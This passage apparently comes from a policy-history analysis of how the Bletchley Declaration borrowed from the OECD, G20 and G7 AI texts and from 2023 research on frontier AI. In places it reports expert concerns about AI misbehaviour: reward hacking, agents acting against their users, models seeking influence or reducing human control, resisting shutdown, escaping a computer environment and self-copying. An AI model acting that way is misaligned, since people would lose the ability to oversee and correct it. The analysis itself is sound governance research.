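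Of the 55 members the OECD listed, 33 represented governments or the European Commission. None came from an institute devoted to existential risk, though several existed by then. The group knew about the subject, but it may have had no member who considered it the most important one. Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind worked for companies where people discussed these risks, and Rotenberg raised loss of control himself.

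The European group did have such a person. CSER's *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019) notes that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, Cambridge's centre for the study of existential risk, was one of the group's 52 experts, and that two CSER researchers also gave advice. Their involvement may help explain why the draft had a section on long-term concerns, but it was not enough to keep the section intact. Similarly, a different membership at the OECD might have got catastrophic risk into a draft but not into the final text.

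The need for consensus would have made that second step difficult. The OECD normally acts by agreement among all its members, which then numbered 36. A government that thought AGI was science fiction would have had little reason to accept a clause about it. No government is on record as objecting to such a clause, so for the OECD this explanation is an inference.

The reason is documented for the European group. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, an ethicist and a philosopher, threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in. Industry representatives had pushed the group to drop its "red lines", the uses of AI it would have called non-negotiable, but in this account the strongest opposition to the long-term section came from scholars. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had helped write that section, later complained that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks", according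 to an extract from his article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*.

Consensus does not always keep extreme risks out, however. Countries also agreed the UN principles on autonomous weapons by consensus, and those principles include a clause on terrorists. Governments seem more willing to name a danger when they already accept that it is real. In 2019 they accepted that terrorists might want weapons but not that an AI system might escape its operators' control.

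The last explanation is that experts doubted the risk. Hagendorff suggested that guidelines left out existential threats because computer scientists wrote most of them, and because "real" experts generally considered strong AI "rather absurd". The dispute in the European group shows that such doubt influenced at least one text. But not all specialists shared it. Over a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed the Asilomar principles, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting in Beijing.

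Doubt about AGI explains why the principles left out the risks of superintelligence, but not why they left out mass-casualty misuse. Someone can think that superintelligence is impossible and still worry that a terrorist will use AI to make a weapon. The OECD's focus on digital security and the weakness of 2019's language models probably better explain why misuse was left out.

The evidence favours the mandate and the need for consensus as explanations. The mandate did not require anyone to raise catastrophic risk, and anyone who did would have had to persuade 36 governments at a time when experts disagreed. Membership and doubt about the risk made both obstacles larger. There is no sign that the drafters considered the danger carefully and decided that "safe" already covered it, and proving that governments intended this broad reading would require such evidence.

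### How the OECD took up the subject before Bletchley

The OECD began to discuss advanced AI through its foresight staff, who study long-term trends, rather than through the committee responsible for the principles. In October 2021, an outside speaker presented *Global Governance of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (Glenn, 2021) to the OECD's network of government foresight specialists. Glenn, who heads a futures research organisation called the Millennium Project, noted that some experts thought AGI was possible within ten years. He argued that countries would probably need at least that long to negotiate an agreement on it, design an international system and start to put it into effect, so they should begin at once, even if AGI might take much longer. One of his suggested models was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

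A year later, on 20 October 2022, the OECD's AI and foresight units held a closed workshop as part of a project called Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks. This was about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The OECD's summary (2022) lists 11 outside experts from Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University, the Future of Life Institute, a philanthropic adviser, and research centres in Oxford, Cambridge, London and Washington. One of them was Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic. The other nine participants were OECD staff, including Perset, who had presented the slides in 2018.

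The participants agreed that AI could produce "critical risks, including potential existential risks", and that these deserved governments' attention. They thought both narrow and general systems could pose such risks. They also argued that many of the risks grow steadily as systems become more capable and more widely used, so governments should act before these risks escalate. Reward hacking was already a small-scale version of a problem that AGI researchers feared.

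They expected that giving language models the ability to act in the world, for example through the internet, would be an important milestone. Such agents could do useful work but might also act against their users' intentions, and the group noted that no robust method existed to prevent this. This description of how people might lose control is much clearer than anything in the OECD's 2019 book.

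The workshop's experts did not go as far on misuse. They mentioned AI in weapons, "particularly in cyber weaponry", and warned that malicious people could use AI to cause physical harm. They also discussed unreliable AI in chemical and nuclear plants. Their list ranges from manipulation and job losses to the declining quality of online data, but it does not include biological weapons.

The agreement is weaker evidence of expert opinion than it first appears. The OECD noted that this was an initial discussion among people "focused on the long-term risks from AI systems", so they were likely to agree that such risks mattered. No government delegates were on the list. One of the closing recommendations was to "start discussing long-term and extreme risks with governments", which suggests that little such discussion had happened by late 2022. The experts cited the principles as an example of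 what consensus-building could achieve and did not propose changing them.

The Expert Group on AI Futures was a broader body. It had 54 experts from at least 21 countries when it first met on 13 July 2023, according to the OECD (2023) summary. Its chairs were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein, a German official who had also served on the 2018 group. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, took part, as did critics of the industry from the AI Now Institute and Access Now. At least two participants worked for the British government, which hosted the Bletchley summit less than four months later.

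The agreement of 2022 did not hold once the group included a wider range of people. Members disagreed about whether AGI was likely, whether it posed existential risks, and how much attention these questions should get compared with the immediate effects of narrow AI. They also disagreed about open-source models, which some saw as a check on the power of large companies and others as an opening for misuse. They did agree that international agreements on current and future harms should come faster, and that the group should report its differences instead of forcing a consensus. Because it did not need a consensus, the group could discuss extreme risks more easily than governments could in a text that dozens of them had to approve.

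In its concept note for the group, the OECD wrote that experts disagreed about the likelihood and timing of AGI, but that there was "broad consensus" that governments should plan for the possibility and reduce its risks well in advance. The OECD remained cautious in a 2024 outlook. It described the argument that people could lose control of AGI, but added that the argument's plausibility was disputed and that some thought the debate distracted from nearer risks.

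The group had no power to amend the principles. It informally advised a working party of government officials, in 90-minute meetings every six to eight weeks, and planned to produce meeting summaries and reports. The OECD described the group's work as part of the mission to "help implement the OECD AI Principles", which took the existing text as given. When the Bletchley summit opened on 1 November 2023, all ten principles still had their 2019 wording.

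## What did the Bletchley Declaration take from the earlier texts?

The Bletchley Declaration never mentions the OECD, the G20 or the 2019 principles. The text published by the UK Government refers only to "existing international fora", "other relevant initiatives" and the international community's "efforts so far". But much of its first three paragraphs is built from language that governments had already agreed elsewhere, some of it less than eight weeks before the summit.

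### The G20 ministers' words of 2019

Bletchley's first paragraph ends by welcoming efforts "to foster public trust and confidence in AI systems to fully realise their potential". In June 2019 the G20 ministers had written that they wanted to "foster public trust and confidence in AI technologies and fully realize their potential". Apart from spelling, the only changes are from "technologies" to "systems" and from "and" to "to". The second change makes public trust a means of getting the benefits of AI rather than a separate aim. The OECD governments had reasoned the same way in 2019, when they called trustworthiness a key factor in the adoption of AI.

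The ministers' sentence comes from the body of their statement, where they explained why they were attaching the G20 AI Principles. The Bletchley governments therefore repeated the case for having principles, not one of the principles themselves. The same Bletchley sentence also closely matches two phrases from nearby paragraphs of the ministers' statement, "inclusive economic growth" and "efforts undertaken so far".

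The Bletchley Declaration may have taken the shared phrase from the 2019 G20 statement, from a US executive order of February 2019, or from a later text. The order had already linked public trust and confidence in AI technologies to realising their full potential, so the G20 ministers may have borrowed the phrase themselves.

### The New Delhi declaration of 2023

There is much stronger evidence that the Bletchley Declaration copied from the G20 (2023) New Delhi Leaders' Declaration of 9 September. Most of the G20 text is about subjects such as debt, hunger and climate change, but a short passage on AI lists eleven subjects that "must be addressed": human rights, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, biases, privacy, data protection, and transparency and explainability (counted as one).

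Bletchley's third paragraph lists the same eleven subjects in the same order, with "biases" changed to "bias mitigation" and "must be addressed" to "needs to be addressed". The list is odd because it mixes things to protect, such as privacy, with a harm to prevent (bias), a tool of government (regulation) and a branch of philosophy (ethics), so two groups of officials would be very unlikely to write it independently.

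The "pro-innovation" sentence also follows New Delhi closely. The G20 leaders promised to pursue a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that maximises the benefits of AI and "takes into account the risks associated with the use of AI". The Bletchley governments made three changes:

- They added "proportionate" to the description of the approach.
- They replaced the promise to pursue it with a statement that countries "should consider the importance of" it.
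- They cut "the use of", leaving "the risks associated with AI".

The last change could matter for loss of control, because the shorter phrase more clearly covers a model that escapes during training, before anyone uses it. But the change may only have been stylistic.

A third borrowing is in the last paragraph, where the signatories want the benefits of AI to be "harnessed responsibly for good and for all". The New Delhi passage is headed "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Responsibly for Good and for All".

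The G20 leaders also reaffirmed their commitment to the G20 AI Principles. The Bletchley Declaration does not repeat that commitment and notes only that cooperation on "common principles and codes of conduct" is relevant. A country could therefore sign it without endorsing the 2019 principles.

The New Delhi passage required little of anyone, which must have made it easy to reuse. The leaders promised to promote international cooperation and "further discussions" on governing AI. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) gave China, India, Russia and the United States full marks for keeping that promise.

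### The OECD's vocabulary

The Bletchley Declaration uses many of the OECD's terms but few of its sentences. The OECD Recommendation, as first adopted, called in its preamble for a "human-centric approach to trustworthy AI". The Bletchley Declaration says that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible".

These words were in the text before the final negotiations. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported on a leaked draft, dated 16 October, which said that AI "must" be "human-centric, safe, trustworthy and responsible". The final version changed "must" to "should". It also moved "safe" out of the list into its own phrase, which made the word more prominent but the sentence clumsier.

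The Bletchley Declaration changed the meaning of other OECD terms. It says that "all actors have a role to play", but its actors include nations, civil society and universities, most of which the OECD would call stakeholders rather than AI actors. The declaration comes closer to the OECD's idea that an actor's duties depend on its role when it gives developers of frontier AI a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

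The Bletchley Declaration mentions the lifecycle once, stating that "safety must be considered across the AI lifecycle". Unlike the OECD principles, it does not define the term, so it leaves open whether the lifecycle starts with a model's design or its release.

In both texts, accountability depends on the context. The OECD principles apply it to "the proper functioning of AI systems", while the Bletchley Declaration encourages "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" only on the "plans to measure, monitor and mitigate" harmful capabilities made by developers and others. A company can give a good account of its plans and still release a system that fails. But plans exist before any harm occurs, so the Bletchley wording deals more directly with what a company does in advance.

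The Bletchley Declaration's first paragraph refers to "inclusive economic growth, sustainable development and innovation", which is close to the heading of the OECD's first principle, "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being". The declaration mentions wellbeing two sentences earlier.

The Bletchley Declaration borrowed the general language around the OECD's 2019 safety standard but left out the language most important for catastrophic risk. It has no counterpart to "unreasonable safety risk", "foreseeable use or misuse" or the duty to keep traceable records, all of which come from Principle 1.4. Its language on the dangers themselves is new.

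The Bletchley Declaration also omits "democratic values" and "the rule of law". China had accepted both phrases in the G20 AI Principles, so a Chinese objection may not explain the omission. The Declaration may simply have followed the more recent New Delhi passage on AI, which contains neither phrase.

### Copying, shared ideas and stock phrases

Two diplomatic texts can resemble each other for several reasons, and each needs different evidence. The evidence for copying is a long run of words, or an unusual list in the same order, that also appears in an earlier text the drafters could have read. A marked-up draft, or a negotiator who named the source, would confirm it.

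Comparing the texts can show that governments shared an idea, even if they worded it differently, but it doesn't show where the idea came from. For example, ISO/IEC Guide 51 included the idea of safety across a lifecycle long before the OECD applied it to AI.

"Human-centric" and "inclusive growth" are diplomatic commonplaces that also appear in passages on subjects unrelated to AI. In the New Delhi declaration, the G20 leaders used "human-centric" for the whole system of international cooperation and "inclusive growth" in a heading about the world economy. Finding either term in a text on AI is therefore weak evidence of where the wording came from.

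| Bletchley Declaration | Earlier wording | Earlier text | Likely relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "public trust and confidence in AI systems" | "public trust and confidence in AI technologies" | G20 ministers' statement, 2019 | copied, perhaps indirectly |
| eleven subjects that need "to be addressed" | the same eleven, in the same order | New Delhi, 2023 | copied |
| "pro-innovation and proportionate governance and regulatory approach" | "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" | New Delhi, 2023 | copied |
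| "responsibly for good and for all" | "Responsibly for Good and for All" | New Delhi, 2023 | copied |
| "across the AI lifecycle" | "throughout their entire lifecycle" | OECD, 2019 | shared idea |
| "all actors have a role to play" | "according to their respective roles" | OECD, 2019 | shared idea |
| "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" | "based on their roles, the context" | OECD, 2019 | shared idea |
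| "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" | "human-centric approach to trustworthy AI" | OECD, 2019 | commonplace by 2023 |
| "inclusive economic growth" | "inclusive economic growth" | G20 ministers' statement, 2019 | commonplace |
| "national circumstances" | "national needs, priorities and circumstances" | G20 ministers' statement, 2019 | commonplace |

The closest thing to testimony comes from Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's representative for the summit, who answered MPs' questions a week after it began. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he mentioned earlier work on AI by the G7, the United Nations and the OECD, and "a line in the G20 communiqué". The British team therefore knew about the G20's text, but Clifford did not say that anyone had copied from it. The wording alone does not show whether British officials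 added the New Delhi sentences or another delegation, such as India's, asked for them.

*The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, a commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dismissed the outcome as a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". That fairly describes some of the borrowed sentences, but platitudes can be useful to negotiators because nobody objects to them.

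### Which signatories had agreed to similar words before?

Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 23 had already accepted the 2019 principles in some form, either by adhering to the OECD Recommendation or as members of the G20. The position on 1 November 2023 was:

| Group | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| OECD adherents in the G20 | 11 | Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom, the United States |
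| OECD adherents outside the G20 | 8 | Chile, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine |
| G20 members that had not adhered | 4 | China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia |
| In neither group | 5 | Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, the United Arab Emirates |

The European Union, a G20 member, also signed the Bletchley Declaration, and by May 2024 the OECD (2024) counted it among the adherents to its AI principles. New Zealand, an OECD member, joined the declaration in October 2024.

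Four of the five countries in neither group had some connection to the OECD or the G20. The United Arab Emirates had people in the OECD's group of experts, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda belong to the African Union, which became a G20 member at the New Delhi summit. But none of the five had individually accepted the 2019 principles through either body, so the Bletchley Declaration did more than repeat a commitment they had already made.

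Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa were in the G20 but did not sign the Bletchley Declaration. Neither did 22 of the OECD's 38 members, though many of them were indirectly linked to it through the European Union's signature.

The US and China had both backed the G20 AI Principles in 2019 and agreed to the list of eleven subjects in New Delhi, so they conceded nothing new by accepting the list again at Bletchley. The new step was accepting a paragraph on catastrophic harm alongside it. Clifford told the MPs that all 28 countries had signed, "including, for the first time, the US and China", which is true of a statement on frontier AI but not of AI texts in general.

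The table also suggests why the drafters took whole sentences from the G20 but only vocabulary from the OECD. China, India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia had not signed the OECD text, and might have seen a recognisably OECD sentence as a rule written by other countries. All four had helped to agree the New Delhi text. This explanation is inferred from the lists of signatories, and the drafters may have used the New Delhi text simply because it was the most recent one available.

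### What the borrowing did

Governments and experts at Bletchley held different views of extreme risk. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, described a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Some people feared human extinction, while optimists, including Meta's representatives, thought the dangers of AI relatively mild. Martin placed himself in a middle group that saw a series of separate, manageable problems. He also wrote that Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had trouble balancing a remote existential threat against a positive message, while US Vice-President Kamala Harris made clear that Washington was focused on practical measures.

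The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) nevertheless describes "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". Martin and the government could both be right if the consensus was more about the wording of the text than the beliefs behind it.

The borrowed passages probably made that kind of consensus easier. An official from a sceptical government could tell ministers at home that most of the first three paragraphs repeated existing policy, so the material on frontier AI was mainly what remained to argue about. Reusing sentences that many governments had already approved would also have saved time, as officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, nine days after the date of the leaked draft. The signatories also avoided ranking the two kinds of danger. They called the everyday issues "critically important" and said that understanding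 frontier risks was "especially urgent", so each government could stress whichever it preferred.

All of this is inference. Clifford declined to describe the negotiations to the MPs, but he did say, in an answer about working with China, that the British team had to keep the text "relatively high-level". Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*, similarly saw the declaration as a compromise between rivals with conflicting aims and legal systems, and thought this explained its lack of firm commitments.

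*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), co-written by a member of a United Nations advisory body on AI, argues instead that countries could unite around vague, long-term risks more easily than around near-term ones. If so, the frontier paragraph was easier to agree on than the everyday harms.

The New Delhi list suggests how both explanations could be true. It includes "regulation" as a subject to address without specifying whether there should be more or less of it. China could accept that as readily as the United States could, even though Clifford considered China's rules on AI models much stricter than anything in the West. Near-term harms were easy to agree on in this form because the G20 leaders had already removed everything that countries might dispute.

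Borrowing the list also kept attention on those harms. Meyer read it as acknowledging many people's concerns about AI's immediate effects, as opposed to fears of a rogue AI in the future. The immediate harms were also a point of contention at the summit. When MPs asked where agreement had been hardest, Clifford named the breadth of "safety" among the big unanswered questions and said he considered unacceptable bias a safety risk.

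But although the Bletchley Declaration recognized the everyday harms, most of the new work it set out was on frontier AI. The agenda near its end is for "addressing frontier AI risk", and the research network that the governments resolved to support is for "frontier AI safety". For the wider range of risks, the governments promised to cooperate through existing bodies and initiatives. A government worried mainly about biased hiring software could quote a sentence that called the problem urgent, but to work on it with other countries, it would mostly have to go back to bodies such as the OECD and the G20.

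## What did the Bletchley Declaration add, and where did the additions come from?

Most of the new material in the Bletchley Declaration is in its fourth paragraph, on the dangers of frontier AI, and its seventh, on what developers should do about them. Neither paragraph has a counterpart in the 2019 principles or the New Delhi declaration. But researchers, AI companies and the American and British governments had all published versions of these ideas earlier in 2023.

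### A class of systems defined by capability

The 2019 principles applied to every AI system, from a film recommender to the most capable language model. Risk management depended on the context, but governments had no agreed way to single out the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe. At Bletchley, they agreed to single them out by capability. The declaration defines the frontier of AI as mainly general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

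This definition is British. It appears almost word for word in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the summit from late September. There the government acknowledged that it was building on definitions that "various civil society and corporate actors" already used. It did not name them, but there are four likely candidates:

- In May, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, loosely defined the frontier as models that are close to or above the average capabilities of the best existing ones, and that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities.
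- In early July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, used "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks.
- On 21 July, seven American companies made voluntary commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), about models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered this explicit focus on frontier models notable.
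- Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body. According to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, it defined frontier models as large, versatile models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models".

The industry definition is the closest in wording, and British officials probably started from it. They made one important change, from "exceed" to "match or exceed". Read literally, the companies' definition covered only models more capable than the best existing ones, so it left out everything already on the market. The British version and the Bletchley Declaration both included the best existing models.

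Anderljung and colleagues instead defined the category by danger. They included models that "could" be dangerous, not only those known to be, because developers need to take precautions before they know what a model can do. In practice the two definitions may not differ much, since they also advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models might be dangerous.

The Bletchley Declaration's definition of frontier AI also included "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". Anderljung and colleagues had left narrow models out because they thought more targeted rules would suit a tool built to make pathogens more virulent. The broader scope is better for addressing mass-casualty misuse, since a specialised biological design tool could be more dangerous than a chatbot. But the requirement to "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most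 advanced models comes after the mention of narrow AI, so it is unclear whether narrow tools must meet it too.

### Intentional misuse and issues of control

The 2019 principles referred to "foreseeable use or misuse", which left room to argue that the drafters did not mean to include planned attacks. The Bletchley Declaration refers to "intentional misuse", which clearly includes deliberate attacks, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them.

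Anderljung and colleagues had written about severe harm from "intentional misuse or accident", but that phrase is too common to prove that the Declaration borrowed from them. Pairing misuse with a second, unintended danger is a little more distinctive. Shevlane and colleagues paired it with misalignment, in which a model uses its abilities harmfully without anyone intending it. In September the UK government announced that the summit would focus on misuse and loss of control. The Declaration likewise pairs misuse with "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

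That phrase fills the gap in the 2019 definition of an AI system, which had a term for the objectives people set but none for the objectives a model learns. "Alignment" describes how well the two match. Experts at the OECD's closed workshop had discussed the same problem a year earlier, but there is no sign that the Bletchley drafters used the experts' summary.

The drafters seem to have considered stronger language. The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023) reported that a leaked draft described systems that could "seek to increase their own influence" and "reduce human control". Neither phrase is in the final declaration, but both appear in *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the UK government published a week before the summit. The paper attributed the fear to "some experts" and noted that others contested it.

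In the discussion paper, officials described two ways of losing control. An AI system might actively reduce human control, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures. The officials thought that current systems lacked the ability. Alternatively, people might hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or better, until taking them back becomes too difficult. The Declaration's phrase "issues of control" is vague enough to cover both, but a government could also take it to mean an ordinary software fault.

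The Bletchley governments said one reason for these dangers was that the capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". This matters for the OECD's six steps of risk management, because they require a developer to assess risks before choosing safeguards. Unpredictable capabilities were also the first of three problems that Anderljung and colleagues used to justify regulation. The second was the difficulty of preventing misuse after release, and the third was that models can spread quickly through open publication, theft or imitation.

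The Declaration does not address the third problem, so it did not resolve the tension in the 2019 principles between keeping dangerous models away from attackers and encouraging governments to share "AI knowledge".

### Named domains and catastrophic harm

The OECD discussed cyberattacks at length in its 2019 book but did not mention biological weapons. At Bletchley, governments wrote that they were "especially concerned" about risks in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and about AI amplifying disinformation.

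The American companies had made more specific commitments in July. They promised to test how their models might "lower barriers to entry" for biological, chemical and radiological weapons, help find and exploit software flaws, or copy themselves. The Bletchley text names cybersecurity and biotechnology but no weapons, and it leaves out chemical and radiological dangers and self-copying. Both domains were already in the British draft of 16 October, according to Gulf News' *UK pushes to label AI as capable of ‘catastrophic harm’*. They may have come from the White House text, but anyone following the subject in 2023 could have chosen them.

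The evidence on biology was thin at the time, so naming it in the Declaration was a judgement about where to look first. In its discussion paper, the UK government reported that experts disagreed about how much AI would add to the danger, and that studies had not yet compared the help people got from models with what they could find through a web search.

The draft of 16 October warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities" of AI models. In the final text, the harm is "serious, even catastrophic" and comes from the "most significant capabilities". The first change strengthened the sentence slightly and the second softened it, but the final text kept "catastrophic". That word ruled out a reading the 2019 principles had allowed, that the governments had only ordinary product risks in mind.

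No single source explains the Declaration's use of "catastrophic". Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues had used the word for harm to whole societies in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022). They wrote it to accompany the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. Where "catastrophic risks are present" in a system, NIST advised safely stopping its development and deployment until people could manage them. The White House commitments named the framework as an example of standards for frontier AI safety, but the Bletchley Declaration neither names the framework nor includes its advice to stop.

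### A stronger responsibility for developers

Principle 1.5 did not rank AI actors by responsibility, so a developer and a deployer could each blame the other after an attack. The Bletchley governments wrote that those who develop frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, especially if a system is "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". This makes it harder for a developer to argue that safety was mainly someone else's job, though a deployer may still share the blame.

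The Declaration said developers should meet this responsibility through safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". Shevlane and colleagues had already described evaluations for extreme risks, in which testers would first check a model for dangerous abilities, such as giving usable instructions for a biological weapon or breaking out of a computer environment. They would then check whether the model was inclined to cause harm, for example by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody had given it. Shevlane and colleagues said developers should treat any model capable of extreme harm as highly dangerous and release it only with very strong controls.

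The OECD's 2019 AI lifecycle included a testing stage, but not a search for dangerous abilities. The Bletchley wording covers both but requires neither, and it doesn't specify who should do the testing. The companies had already promised the White House "internal and external red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. At Bletchley, governments mentioned safety testing without the word "external", although they planned to develop "relevant public sector capability", which could include their own testers.

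The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), is direct evidence of where this clause came from. It described the Declaration as building on the "emerging processes" for AI safety that the government had announced the week before. The White House had similarly said in July that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them.

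### Research and further summits

Under the 2019 principles, the OECD monitored national policies, but nobody was responsible for tracking the most extreme risks. The Bletchley governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit. The UK government also told Parliament about a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which Yoshua Bengio would lead.

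The plan follows the objectives the UK government set in September for the summit. These included a shared understanding of the risks, a "forward process" for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, and joint research on evaluating models. All four appear in the Declaration in some form.

Governments needed the research network because they could not set sensible limits on abilities that nobody knew how to measure, but the Declaration gave it no budget, staff or deadline. According to the UK government summary of the summit, participants considered potential "leaps in capability" particularly pressing, along with misuse and loss of control. The Declaration mentions only a "rapid and uncertain rate of change" and includes no plan for what governments would do if a leap occurred.

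### The G7's Hiroshima principles

Two days before the summit, leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) large advanced economies welcomed two texts on advanced AI, according to their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). The first, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, contains 11 principles that "build on the existing OECD AI Principles".

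The G7 kept some of the 2019 wording that the Bletchley drafters left out. It called for testing to make systems safe "throughout their entire lifecycle so that they do not pose unreasonable risks", and for developers to try to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable. The G7's consultation text, *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, was even closer to the OECD's wording. It used the phrase "robustness, safety and security", but the final version replaced "robustness" with "trustworthiness".

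The Hiroshima principles also state that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in a way that facilitates terrorism, enables criminal misuse or poses "substantial risks to safety, security, and human rights", which is close to a prohibition. The draft applied this to systems that pose such risks, but the final version applies it to how organisations develop or deploy them, so a developer could argue that it may keep a dangerous model if it handles the model safely. The final version still goes further than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

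The second text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023), is voluntary and more detailed. It calls for testing at several points in the lifecycle, particularly before release. Its list of risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, self-replicating models, and a "chain reaction" that could affect up to an entire city.

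Much of that list came from the White House. The G7 and the White House used nearly the same sentence on cyber capabilities, including the caution that these could have "useful defensive applications". In July, the White House had also promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct. The shared wording and the stated plan are strong evidence that the White House influenced the G7 text.

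The case that the Hiroshima texts influenced Bletchley is much weaker. The G7 wrote about "advanced AI systems" rather than frontier AI, and the British draft already included "catastrophic" harm and the two named domains two weeks before the G7 finished its texts. The Bletchley governments did mention "common principles and codes of conduct", which could refer to the Hiroshima texts but does not name them. Both groups more likely drew on the same American and British work.

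| Bletchley addition | Gap in the 2019 principles | Closest earlier source | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | no separate class of systems | UK government, September | nearly the same definition |
| "intentional misuse" | unclear whether misuse includes crime | Anderljung and colleagues, July | resemblance |
| "issues of control" | no term for goals a model learns | UK government, September | the summit's stated focus |
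| Cybersecurity and biotechnology | biological weapons not discussed | White House, July | resemblance |
| "catastrophic" harm | no reference to scale | several, including NIST, January | resemblance |
| "particularly strong responsibility" | no ranking of AI actors | UK "emerging processes", October | stated by the UK |
| Testing and evaluations | no search for dangerous abilities | Shevlane and colleagues, May | resemblance |
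| Research and summits | no tracking of extreme risk | UK government, September | the summit's stated objectives |

All seven G7 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration two days after accepting firmer language. The larger group at Bletchley included China, India and Saudi Arabia, which may explain why the Declaration has no prohibition, though possibly nobody proposed one.

### What the wording left open

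The definition of frontier AI depends on the word "today's". If it refers to November 2023, the threshold is about the level of GPT-4, and many current models exceed it, including some that anyone can download. If it refers to whenever the definition is read, a model can leave the category without becoming any safer. For example, if the world's best model can help a novice make a pathogen, it can still give the same help two years later, when 20 better models exist and it is no longer at the frontier.

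Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for regulation and expected others to refine it. They suggested starting with models trained using very large amounts of computing power, then adding weaker ones once people knew which abilities were dangerous. Another approach is a capability threshold, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes as a predefined ability that triggers extra safety measures. Such a threshold stays in place when better models appear, but the Bletchley Declaration does not set one.

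The Declaration does not define "catastrophic" either, although Shevlane and colleagues had already defined extreme damage as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, or comparable disruption to society. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 300 people and cost $5 billion would not meet that definition, but under the Declaration, governments could disagree about whether it was catastrophic or merely serious.

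Leaving the word undefined probably made agreement easier, and it did little immediate harm because no duty depended on it. The missing definition would matter more in a rule that required a developer to stop. Even detailed company policies can be unclear on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer's policy relied mainly on phrases such as "severe harm", and it calls for explicit estimates of the probability and size of harm.

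The declaration's largest omission is a duty to stop developing or releasing a dangerous model. A developer that tested its model, found that it could help cause mass deaths and released it anyway would have ignored its "particularly strong responsibility", but would not have broken any specific commitment in the text. Several of the declaration's likely sources had proposed responses to this situation. Shevlane and colleagues thought that sufficiently worrying results should lead a developer to delay or pause training. Anderljung and colleagues wanted test results to determine whether a developer could release a model. The Bletchley governments adopted much of these researchers' account of the danger but few of their proposals for addressing it.

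Governments promised little action of their own. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. The word "appropriate" occurs nine times in the Declaration, and each government can decide what it means. That flexibility is reasonable where evidence is uncertain and legal systems differ, but it also allows a government to claim it kept its word even if all it does is attend the next summit.

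### Did the frontier framing favour large companies?

Some critics objected to the new category before the summit opened, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* collected several of their arguments. In July, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" a "moving-target term" that kept existing models out of "governance, regulation, and attention". Others argued that AI companies had promoted the concept to delay regulation and protect their current products.

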